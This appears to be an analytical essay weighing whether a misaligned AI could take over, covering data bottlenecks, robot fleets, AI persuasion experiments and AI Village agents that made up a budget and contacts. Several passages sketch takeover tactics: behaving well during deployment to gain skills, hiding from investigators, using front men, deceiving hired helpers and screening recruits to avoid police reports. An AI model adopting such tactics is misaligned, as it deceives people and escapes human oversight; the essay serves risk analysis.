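The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep raising its scores on its own tests without getting much better at anything else.

Reed cites the uneven abilities of AIs as evidence that practice is necessary. Models passed law exams long before they could do a lawyer's job. He also points to the training company Mechanize, where an engineer may spend a week building an exercise to correct one failure in a leading model. That looks more like learning one skill at a time than acquiring a general ability. Still, "nobody" is too strong, since both people and language models manage some tasks passably on the first try. Reed needs only the weaker claim, which seems right,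 that the best performers in most fields have practised. An AI would probably need more than a passable first try to beat experienced generals or investigators.

Reed compares training a language model to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. The internet is full of writing about running companies and negotiating with armed groups, but it has few records of every step someone took in doing so. Code is an exception, because the text of a program is the finished work. I find this persuasive about the public internet, but less so about data in general. Companies hold emails, recorded calls and logs of their employees' work, and AI companies can pay for more data. OpenAI reportedly hired over 100 former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. Much of the data that Reed describes as nonexistent is private or hasn't been recorded yet, so the difficulty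 of getting it depends on money and permission.

Reed is right that a better learner gains nothing if there is no relevant data. But his point about sample efficiency is weaker if there is a small amount, or if someone could collect the data in a month, because a better learner could then gain a great deal.

His doubts about simulation are well founded where success is hard to check. He cites a finding that human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions an automatic grader accepted on a set of programming tasks. If graders make so many mistakes with code, they will probably do worse with a test of whether an AI could become president. But in chess or mathematics, an AI can generate its own problems and check the answers reliably, so his doubts don't apply there.

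Reed considers his point about preferences more fundamental and also more speculative. He argues, crediting the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, that people reveal what they want through what they do. Until someone offers them a product, there may be no fact about whether they want it, and so nothing for a simulation to copy. He describes spending weeks planning for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours, only for the other players to make his plans useless within minutes. He expects the plans of a superintelligence just out of the laboratory to fail in a similar way.

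An AI probably couldn't predict people's reactions perfectly, but it could predict a lot from their past behaviour and learn more by asking them. It would be most likely to need experiments in situations without precedent, such as an AI offering people a share of power, and a takeover might involve several of these. Even then, it might need only a few trials to find out what works. It would therefore need some contact with people, but not necessarily much.

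### Forethought's reply

Forethought, a research organisation, concluded in 2026 that data shortages would slow the early stages of an intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating. Its main argument is that a learning algorithm can handle more tasks than a network it has trained. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero can train networks to master either game. Similarly, evolution shaped human learning for hunting on the savanna, yet people now use it for string theory. Automated researchers could develop an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person and apply it to small amounts of real data, without having to know every job in advance.

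Forethought accepts that AI systems would lose some help as they improved. Today's models learn about AI research from millions of articles and programs written by humans, but no such material would exist for techniques that AI systems had just invented. Creating examples better than any human's would also be harder than collecting examples from human experts. But Forethought thinks these handicaps would slow each stage of progress by about the same proportion. If one stage would have taken four months and the next one month, and each takes 50% longer, they take six months and a month and a half, so progress still speeds up. Forethought would be surprised if these handicaps made the whole process take more than twice as long.

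This argument depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. If it made the first stage 1.5 times as long and the next stage six times as long, both would take six months and progress would not accelerate. The handicap might grow like this if AI systems wrote their own tests, each generation inherited the last one's mistakes, and fewer and fewer people could spot them. It might also shrink, since more capable systems should write better tests. Reed's warning about misleading scores is therefore a serious objection to Forethought's conclusion, but nobody has measured how the handicap changes.

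After this process, the AI would still need data about ordinary jobs. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, an AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. That seems like plenty for routine work, but it may be too little for rare events, since 1,000 power station operators could easily go four months without a serious accident. Recordings also don't show what would have happened if people had acted differently, so an AI that wanted to do better than the people it watched would eventually have to try things itself.

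Forethought acknowledges that companies might refuse to share their data because it often gives them an advantage over competitors. It expects competition and well-designed contracts to overcome this, and guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. It is less confident about the beginning of the process, when it thinks data shortages could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

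Both sides think that AI will need real-world data for most jobs, but they disagree about how much and how soon. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a news article that sets Reed against Tom Davidson of Forethought, describes the dispute as mostly about timing. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera, the first months of recordings would not be good enough, and that such delays would add up to years. Davidson points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than Waymo needed to train its cars.

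The teenager has also spent 16 years moving around in the physical world and watching other people drive. A learning algorithm developed on digital tasks would lack that background unless its developers supplied it. The comparison with evolution also doesn't settle whether such an algorithm would work outside a data centre, because human learning evolved in physical bodies, among predators and rivals, over millions of years. Humans can learn string theory, which is evidence that an algorithm can transfer from the physical world to abstract problems, but we have less evidence about transfer in the other direction. Forethought's best answer is that researchers could check for transfer along the way, first between very different digital tasks and then on a few physical ones.

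### Learning on the job

The most obvious objection to Reed is that an AI that learned quickly enough from experience could leave the laboratory clumsy and become expert within days. Reed anticipates this and asks how anyone could design such an AI without a varied set of real problems to test it on.

That objection is weaker than his others. Designers might need varied problems without needing a sample of every job in the economy, and an AI company has plenty of real problems in its own offices. They also don't need to find the perfect algorithm. One that learned about as well as a bright apprentice would make Reed's first four premises much less reassuring, because the AI could practise after it had begun work.

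People take years to master a difficult trade. An AI could shorten this by having copies work in many places and pool what they learn. A thousand copies would collect more than 80 years of experience in a month. This works well for tasks that happen often and give quick results, such as answering customers or finding software bugs, but badly when results take years or the occasion is rare, as with an election campaign, where a thousand copies would still see only one result.

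Learning on the job answers Reed's claim about skill better than his claim about isolation, because the AI would still have to act in the world and make mistakes there, some of them visible. Learning this way could also be slow. Developers could not let self-driving cars learn by crashing, so progress took decades, whereas AlphaZero mastered chess in hours. A misaligned AI would care less about crashes, but if it needed to stay hidden, it would have to be just as careful to avoid failures that people might investigate.

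### Feedback that customers supply

Reed says it would be great news if superintelligence depended on slow and expensive deployment. People would have time to notice problems, and an AI that had never left the laboratory would be unlikely to take over suddenly. But companies already want to deploy AI widely because that is how they make money. If deployment gives a misaligned AI the practice it needs, lack of feedback can become less of an obstacle without the AI doing anything to cause this.

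An AI might behave well because it expects to fail if it tries anything else. Its developer could sell it to thousands of companies, which would give it access to their files, correct its mistakes and tell it how their customers reacted. The developer could then use some of this to train the next version. After a few years the AI may be good at negotiating, managing projects and handling unfamiliar equipment, all of which would be useful in a takeover. It could learn these skills without stealing data or running secret experiments. It would get even more practice if, by Reed's own suggestion, AI companies took over whole industries to get better data.

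Few customers would ask the AI to evade investigators or hold on to power against an army, and Reed's premises suggest that this lack of practice would make it worse at both. The developer would decide which experiences went into training, unless the AI learned continuously as it worked. Every deployment also gives people information about the AI.

How much protection this leaves depends on whether a takeover would need skills that nobody practises in ordinary work. A locksmith has learned most of what a burglar needs to know about locks without breaking into anything, but he hasn't learned how to avoid the police. An AI with years of legitimate experience would be in a similar position, and it would also know a lot about the companies that employed it.

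## Acting on the physical world without a body

An AI that worked for a factory's owner might know exactly how to run the factory but be unable to pick up a spanner. People often call this a lack of "embodiment", but they use the word for two different claims. One is that a mind needs a body to become intelligent. The other is that an intelligent agent needs actuators to get things done. The AI in this example is already intelligent, so the second claim matters much more for what it could do.

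### Whether intelligence needs a body

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, favoured something like the first claim. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts that Turing wrote in 1948 that the sure way to make an intelligent machine was to replace every part of a man with machinery and let it roam the countryside, finding things out for itself. Turing decided this was too hard with the technology of his day. Brooks says researchers long expected that learning language would also require experience of the real world. He accepts that they were wrong, because language models learned from text alone, and says this astonished him and most of the field.

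A body may still help an AI learn some abilities more efficiently, such as an intuitive grasp of physics. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a research group on robot safety, write that many researchers hold this view, and that it fits with language models still being poor at spatial reasoning. In *Glamour muscles*, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) doubt that movement has any special status. They argue that choosing a movement and choosing a word are both ways of selecting an action, and that a program without a body could learn the same causes and effects from a large enough dataset, although a robot might collect the data faster.

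Language models learned to write code without bodies. A body is therefore unnecessary for many of the abilities a takeover would use, though it might still help with physical movement.

### What a network connection can do

A program that can only send and receive data can still sell its work, buy goods, write to people and operate equipment connected to a network. Other jobs need a person or a machine on site.

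| Aim | What the program can do over a network | What still needs physical presence |
|---|---|---|
| Get money | Sell services, trade, make payments | Nothing, unless it sells physical goods |
| Run a power station | Change the settings of connected equipment | Replace worn parts, deliver fuel |
| Make a new machine | Design it and order the parts | Mine the metal, make the parts, assemble them |
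| Do an experiment | Book a laboratory, control connected instruments | Prepare samples, load and clean the instruments |
| Build a data centre | Commission the design and hire builders | Lay the foundations, install and repair the servers |

With enough money, the program could hire people to do much of the work in the last column. But if nobody does this work, the program can't make up for it by sending more messages.

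Connected equipment also does only what its designers built it to do. A program can open and close a connected valve, but it can't make the valve replace its own worn seal. Network access is therefore more useful for stopping or damaging a system than for keeping it running. A power station may run for days without a repair but not for years, so the need for physical presence grows with time.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the lack of a body is a serious obstacle for an AI. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they write that being on a computer connected to the internet "isn't much of a limitation". They argue that an AI with internet access can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do, and that it can get people to help, much as some crime bosses ran their empires from prison. It could take control of robots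 through hacking or deception, or AI companies might put it in charge of them. They also think a superintelligence might not need robots, only a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory.

The comparison with a remote worker supports what Yudkowsky and Soares say about the middle column of the table. It is less helpful with the last column, because remote workers depend on other people to grow their food and mend their power lines. The crime bosses also had people outside. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that a program could start using a working society's physical resources from a server. That is a strong answer to anyone who thinks the program is stuck there, but it doesn't show that the program could do without the society.

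In the laboratory example, the physical work is supposed to be small enough for two people, but a new technology would probably need more testing than they could do. They also couldn't keep a power station running, so an AI that wanted to outlive its human helpers would need machines to take over their work.

### Humanoid robots in late 2026

Companies installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025), and more than 500,000 in each of the three years before that. Most of these are arms that stand in one place and repeat a few movements. General-purpose robots are meant to do many kinds of work. Most of the investment in them has gone into humanoids, which could in principle use buildings and tools made for people.

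Humanoid robots are still rare. Estimates of 2025 shipments range from about 13,000, in TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026), to about 20,000, in a Reuters investigation published by Khaleej Times as *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026). Shipments in the first nine months of 2026 passed 38,000, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

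Few humanoid robots do the kind of work that would keep an economy going. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts more than 60% of the first half's shipments in entertainment, research and producing training data, and 18% in factories, warehouses and logistics. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites a different count that puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%. The two counts may use different categories, since a robot rented to dance in a shopping centre could be classed as either entertainment or commercial use.

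The humanoid robots that work in factories are slow. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that the Chinese maker UBTECH puts the productivity of its Walker S2 at 30 to 50% of a human worker's. The robot moves parts, stacks boxes and looks for defects. A person has to change its hands when it switches to a different kind of task, and its joints aren't yet durable enough for continuous work. Full-size humanoids typically run for two to four hours, according to TechNode's *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four* (2026).

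Slow work and short running times are smaller problems than they might seem. A robot working at 40% of human speed for 20 hours a day does as much as a person does in eight hours. It would need roughly five to ten fresh batteries over those 20 hours, and some of UBTECH's demonstration robots can already change their own. But this assumes that the robot can do the task and doesn't break down. An analyst at Omdia, a research firm, says in TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* that a humanoid's performance deteriorates quickly on tasks it was not well trained for. Repair crews spend much of their time on such tasks.

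The cost of deploying robots might be less of an obstacle for a misaligned AI than for a company. In *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead* (Jacobs), a McKinsey partner estimates that only about $20 of every $100 spent on deploying robots pays for the machine. The rest goes mainly on protecting people from heavy, fast-moving equipment. An AI that didn't care about injuries could avoid most of that spending, at least where no safety inspector was watching.

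### Language models in charge of robots

Many robots now use two AI systems. A language model plans the task and talks to people, and a second model, called a vision-language-action model, turns camera images and instructions into movements. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested only the planner. Researchers at Andon Labs gave language models control of a small wheeled robot that was simple enough to work without the second model. The language models could drive, turn, take photographs, read a map and send messages.

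In one test, AI models controlled a robot whose job was to deliver butter. The six tasks included finding a parcel, identifying which bag held the butter, detecting that a person had moved, and waiting until the person had taken the butter. Each model tried each task five times. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of its attempts, while three people who controlled the same robot through a web page averaged 95%. No model ever detected that the person had moved. One model drove the robot back to its charger six seconds after announcing its arrival. Another became disoriented while turning to get a better look at a bag, and gave up.

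The models were from 2025, and five attempts per task is a small sample, but the gap is too large to be luck. The robot's body can't explain the gap, because the people used the same robot. A version of Gemini that Google trained specifically to reason about the physical world scored 27%, worse than the ordinary version, so a little training aimed at robots did not solve the problem.

Later models improved quickly at a different kind of robot work. In August 2025, Anthropic asked two teams of its employees, none of them robotics experts, to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, then gave most of the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, while a researcher only plugged in the laptop and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both teams had finished, Opus 4.7 took less than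 ten minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, so the speed came from general progress.

Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot dog behind the ball and knocked the ball roughly towards the starting point, but didn't correct well when it went off course. People with a handheld controller could fetch the ball after some practice. The model was far better than people at writing the code, but worse at reacting quickly to a moving object.

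Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) found in *Claude plays robotics* that a language model's success at controlling a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. They tested several models with a robot arm, a robot dog and a humanoid, mostly in simulation. When the models directed the arm's movements themselves in kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, they succeeded 0 to 5.5% of the time. No model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor, even though the simulation paused while the model was thinking. Controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the models managed fewer than one.

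Language models did much better when they could give instructions to an already trained controller. The best model's success rate with a robot arm also rose from 6% to 32% on a set of ten tasks when it could move a marker over the camera image and ask what object was there and how far away it was. Testing a language model alone could therefore badly underestimate what it could do with a good controller.

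On familiar tasks, every language model did worse when supervising the arm's controller than the controller did alone, because the models overrode its good suggestions. On three new tasks that the controller could not do at all, only the newest Claude model, Mythos Preview, succeeded in a substantial share of attempts. With a real robot dog, no model completed a loop of an office corridor. One dragged a bin with the dog's leg after deciding that the bin was out of the way. The models also planned poorly without feedback. On the harder courses, where they had to write out every movement in advance, two of the best models failed every time, even after 20 practice runs.

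Developers are trying several designs for controllers. One leading model, π0.5, has a separate part that generates movements, and it works fairly well in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen. Alt and colleagues explain that this is due to its varied training data, 97.6% of which consists of recordings from different robots, pictures from the web, and labels that people wrote for the steps of each task. A newer type, the world action model, also predicts how the scene will change. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, written in June 2026, compares three rankings of such models and finds no clear winner. The tests consist largely of picking up objects and putting them down, often in simulation, so even a top-ranked model may be far from being able to repair a pump.

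### Touch and the human hand

Brooks thinks that better learning from video won't give humanoids human dexterity. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already had good ways to record each of them and prepare the recordings for a computer.
2. Human dexterity depends heavily on touch.
3. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.
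4. Companies such as Tesla and Figure plan to train humanoids mainly on video of people's hands, which leaves touch out.
5. So their robots will not become dexterous this way.

For the second premise, he describes an experiment from a Swedish laboratory. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 in each fingertip. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* compares this with two robot hands, which have 17 and 94 touch sensors. Robot hands can also be weak. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, while a well-known five-fingered robot hand can carry four.

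The match experiment is good evidence that touch makes people faster, but it doesn't show that the task is impossible without touch, because the woman did light the match. She could still feel with the rest of her hand, though, and had a lifetime of practice with matches, so a robot with no sense of touch might do much worse. The number of sensors is also only a rough guide to dexterity, because a robot can carry a camera in its palm and nobody knows how many of the 17,000 receptors a given job needs.

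Brooks predicts that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots, but any buyer can check his point that nobody has built a hand with jointed fingers that is strong and durable enough for ordinary industrial use. Factories mostly use grippers with two parallel jaws, as they did in the 1960s, or suction cups.

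However, machines don't have to do a job the way people do it. Brooks notes that shipping companies adopted soft packaging partly because suction cups pick it up easily. An AI could use its intelligence to redesign products and buildings for the robots it had. But today's power stations and mines are built for human hands, and somebody would have to rebuild them first.

### Control software or bodies

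Yudkowsky and Soares say that software limits today's robots more than hardware does. Several Chinese executives agree, and one told an industry panel in March 2026 that the robots' "IQ is too low". Brooks and Inference Magazine put much more of the blame on the bodies. One way to test this is to have a person control the same robot. If the person succeeds where the AI failed, the body was good enough and the AI's control was the problem. If the person fails too, better software may not be enough.

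For both the butter robot and the robot dog, the limiting factor seems to be control, since people could do the tasks with the same machines. A reader of Inference Magazine argued that people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control in hours, so an AI that couldn't do at least as well wouldn't deserve to be called superintelligent. The reader also recalled an old video of a remotely controlled robot tidying a messy house. If the reader is right, an AI could skip most research on robot learning and operate existing robots.

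However, people often struggle to control humanoid robots. Reuters visited a centre in southern China where trainers use headsets and handheld controllers to guide humanoids through jobs such as packing noodles. An experienced trainer gets one usable movement in about 50 attempts, and a novice one in 300. The trainers are intelligent enough for these jobs, but the robot and its controls make them clumsy. Brooks quotes a colleague who says that operators get no sense of force from the robot's wrists, can do little more than open and close its fingers, and work to a precision of about one to three centimetres. An AI wouldn't need the headset and could read every sensor directly, but it would still be limited to the robot's touch sensors.

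Whether software or hardware is the main limit on robots probably depends on the task. Software seems to be the main limit on carrying boxes around a building, while robot hands are a serious limit on threading a cable through a crowded cabinet. Inference Magazine concludes that perfect software would make existing robots useful for some jobs but not for everything people do. Alt and colleagues similarly deny that robotics is a single problem that a superintelligence could solve. They expect robots to gain different abilities over time as people deploy them.

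This disagreement matters because software and hardware improve in different ways. A company that found a much better control program could send it to every compatible robot in a day. A better hand needs new motors and materials, and factories to make them. AI could help design a touch sensor, but simulation can't fully replace testing how the material holds up after a month of heavy use. The effect of a sudden improvement in software would be limited by the robots that already exist, so their number matters.

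### A fleet that doubles every year

Suppose that manufacturers build 10,000 robots in year 0, a little below the lowest count for 2025, and double their output every year. The total built by the end of year n is

10,000 × (2^(n+1) − 1)

| Year | Built that year | Total built | Still working if each lasts three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
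| 3 | 80,000 | 150,000 | 140,000 |
| 5 | 320,000 | 630,000 | 560,000 |
| 10 | 10.2 million | 20.5 million | 17.9 million |

Actual production may grow faster at first. Counterpoint expects shipments to triple in 2026, to more than 50,000. For 2030, IDC (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 shipments, which is close to doubling every year from the actual 2025 figures, and BofA Global Research forecasts 1.2 million. These numbers are all small compared with the human workforce. If doubling somehow continued, the total would not pass three billion until year 18. Three billion is roughly the lower end of Karnofsky's implied figure for the world's working-age population.

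An AI that learned to operate any robot well in year 1 would find only 30,000 of them. In year 5 it would find 630,000, or somewhat fewer after breakdowns. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that the longer AIs take to become very capable, the more robots will be available to them. It also means a very fast intelligence explosion would probably leave the AI more dependent on human workers than a slow one, at least at first.

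Hardware improvements spread through a fleet of robots more slowly than software improvements, but the difference is smaller when the fleet is growing this quickly. About half of all the robots ever built are less than a year old, so if every factory switched to a better hand, half the fleet would have one within a year and three-quarters within two. Better software could also speed up production by making robots worth buying. Reuters found that China's capacity to make humanoids already exceeds commercial demand, partly because the robots aren't clever enough to be useful. If output doubled every six months instead of every year, factories would be making ten million robots a year after five years, provided they could get enough motors, metal and batteries.

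Governments and owners can slow this growth or limit who controls the robots. In July 2026 the United States banned imports of new Chinese humanoids, citing the danger of disruption and cyberattacks among its reasons. Alt and colleagues warn that shutting down a fleet could take time because people might have to visit many warehouses, hospitals and homes. But for now, a humanoid that can't change its own battery will usually stop within about four hours if nobody charges it.

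## Getting people to carry out an AI's plans

As long as robots need people to charge and repair them, an AI that wants physical work done has to get people to help. Sceptics doubt that intelligence would make it good at this. Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler changed the world largely because huge numbers of people obeyed them, less for their intelligence than for their presence, speeches and record of success. An AI that communicated by text or video would find it hard to inspire such devotion.

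Soldiers who may die for a leader probably need some devotion to him, but most workers don't need any to their employer. People load lorries and write software for companies whose owners they have never met. Someone who believes a false story about a job needs no loyalty to the AI, since they don't know an AI is involved. The sceptics are probably right that an AI couldn't easily raise an army in its own name, but only some takeover plans would need one. Their point is stronger for the later stages of a takeover, when people know what the AI wants and it still has to keep them working for it.

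An AI could put a human front man in charge, but sceptics point out that it would then depend on him to keep everyone else loyal. Many advisers have ruled through a king or a president, and some lost everything when the ruler stopped listening. But a front man who owes his money and his best ideas to the AI would also have a lot to lose by breaking with it. If the AI worked through several people, it could survive losing one, though each of them might expose it.

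Sceptics also say that an AI relying on money would be vulnerable because governments could freeze its funds. But governments can freeze only the money they have connected to the AI, so this threat is weak until someone discovers the plan. After that, governments could cut off the funds, and unpaid contractors would soon stop work. If the AI held territory, it would face blockades and sanctions instead. Even Vladimir Putin, who controls a large country, has had trouble imposing his will on a neighbour.

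Finally, the sceptics argue that social skill may not come with general intelligence. People learn it over years of dealing with others, and many clever people never learn it well. Defining superintelligence to include social skill doesn't explain how an AI would acquire it. But language models learn from vast amounts of human conversation and then talk to millions of people, and researchers can now measure how persuasive the models are.

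### Cortés and his allies

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thinks history shows that a small group can recruit on a huge scale with only modest advantages. In an essay for AI Impacts, he describes how Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and Cortés knew little about it. His expedition was illegal, so the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice as large to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army.

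Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, but an uprising drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. By the final assault in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Spaniards made up about 0.5 to 1.2% of the army that took the city.

Kokotajlo credits the victory to somewhat better technology and to diplomatic and strategic skill, which he thinks the Spaniards had gained from earlier conquests. Francisco Pizarro took on the larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers, and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand. Kokotajlo had never heard of Afonso when he began writing. He guessed that there must have been a third conqueror like the other two, then looked for one and found Afonso, which is some evidence that he didn't just pick convenient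 cases. He concludes that the kind of advantage these men had over their opponents might be enough for an AI, and that it wouldn't need to be so persuasive that it could convince anyone of anything.

Historians give the allies much more credit. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, rejects the idea that a few vastly outnumbered Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. According to Kirkus Reviews, he argues that the leaders of indigenous nations had been waiting for a chance to rise against the emperor, and that Cortés skilfully used his alliances with them. The historian Fernando Cervantes says in Mexico News Daily's *Historian’s book strives to better understand Mexico’s Spanish invaders* that the Spaniards could not have succeeded on their own.

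The most important ally was Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Tlaxcaltecs first fought the Spaniards and then joined them. They supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the land, food and a refuge. They didn't foresee that Spain meant to rule directly, because powerful states in the region usually taxed the states they defeated and left them to run their own affairs. The Spaniards later broke the treaties they had signed with their allies.

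People who think an AI could recruit an army can point out that Cortés arrived with almost nothing, learned as he went, and relied on allies who wanted something else to do most of the fighting. The Tlaxcaltecs only had to think that helping him would serve their own aims, even if they didn't know or share his. An AI could make similar offers to a political party, a company or a country that wanted to defeat a rival. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between humans and other humans with AI advisers, in which the side with the advisers wins and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

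Sceptics can reply that Cortés did not create the Tlaxcaltecs' grievance or train their army. He found a coalition that was nearly ready to form, and an AI might not find one. He also had soldiers, horses and guns, and the Tlaxcaltecs fought him before deciding he was worth joining. An AI on a server can't prove its strength that way, though it could prove its usefulness by giving good advice or making money.

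A reader of Kokotajlo's essay thought that European diseases explained most of the conquest. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox arrived after Cortés had fled the capital, that it killed his allies as well as his enemies, and that Afonso won without it. He accepts that epidemics probably helped by spreading chaos. The Spanish conquests are therefore better evidence of what a small group can do in a disrupted and divided society than of what it can do in a stable one.

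### Debate champions and canvassers

The conquistadors made their deals in person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well AI persuades people in writing. In their first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

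The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000, and some also earned more per conversation the closer they came to matching the AI. The debaters, who chose the policies, had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
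|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

Debaters still lost to the AI after using the coaching tool, which let them practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Of the 275 people whom Hackenburg and colleagues assessed individually in the first two experiments, none did better than the AI's average. Of the people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

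Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Groups that made more claims generally changed people's minds more, and the total number of claims predicted this better than the number of accurate ones. Participants mostly couldn't tell when a partner gave them false information.

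So the AI did not win by finding a hidden weakness in human psychology. It might lose much of its lead in a phone call or a meeting, where nobody can take in 300 words at once. But the slowed-down AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world. An AI that persuasive would be a valuable recruiter even if it had no advantage in any single conversation, because a company can run thousands of copies of it at the same time.

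In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

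The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. In the first three experiments, 2,782 people rated the same proposals again five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

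### From a small donation to a serious risk

Someone who helped with a takeover would give up much more than 21 pence. They might have to work for months and risk losing their job or going to prison, and they would have plenty of time to change their mind or ask a friend whether the plan sounded odd. The experiments involved paid survey participants, and a typical conversation ended within 15 minutes. Skill at changing opinions may help an AI recruit people, but the results don't show how much.

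Because the effect fades, an AI that needed a helper in the spring couldn't rely on one good conversation from the previous autumn. But it could keep talking to the person, and a friend who is available every evening may have more influence than a stranger who argues for 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

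Averages can also mislead in the other direction, because a recruiter needs the right few people rather than the typical person. Suppose an AI asks a million people to do something dangerous and illegal, and one in 10,000 agrees. It gains 100 helpers, but if only one in 1,000 of the others tells the police, the police receive about 1,000 reports. Asking everyone works much better for a request that looks innocent, such as moving some boxes. For a request that would alarm most people, the AI would have to guess who was likely to agree, and a wrong guess could expose its plan.

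Paying people avoids much of the difficulty of persuading them. Employers get people to do tiring and sometimes dangerous work for years without changing their beliefs. An AI with money could probably do the same, so persuading people may matter less than making the jobs it offers look normal.

### People who have acted on AI requests

In an early test, four AI agents tried to bring 100 people together in San Francisco to celebrate a story the agents had written. The agents were part of AI Village, a project that gives agents their own computers, internet access and a group chat open to the public. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* says that 23 people came to a park on 18 June 2025, heard the story and voted on how it should continue.

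The agents were poor organisers. In 26 days they sent eight emails to venues. One venue wanted $7,500, but the agents had no money because one of them had made up the event's budget. The same agent made up a list of 93 contacts, and all four agents searched for it for four days, even though people kept telling them it didn't exist. AI Digest eventually asked them to give up on venues and choose a park. An agent also tried to order pizza, but the pizzas that arrived were leftovers from some runners nearby who knew nothing about the event.

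The agents recruited a host, Larissa Schiavo, who answered a post on Twitter. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo recalls that she knew most of the people who came. Some of them may have come for her sake more than for the agents', so 23 is probably an overestimate of how many people the agents attracted by themselves. But an AI that can find one capable, well-connected volunteer can benefit from that person's friends, as human organisers do.

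A year later, newer models organised another party. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), an AI-written account that warns it may contain errors, says they had $1,000 and a week of Schiavo's time. More than 70 people signed up and 15 came. The agents missed cues at the party. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, one agent took it for a knife, another for cloth or a strap, and a third for a blank white rectangle. The better models clearly still depended on someone in the room, though two parties are too few to show a trend.

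*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* cites the first party as an early example of AI getting groups of people to do something physical. Its other example is a language model that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a nonexistent Halloween parade. These cases show that people will go somewhere because of something an AI wrote, at least when the outing sounds fun and takes only an evening.

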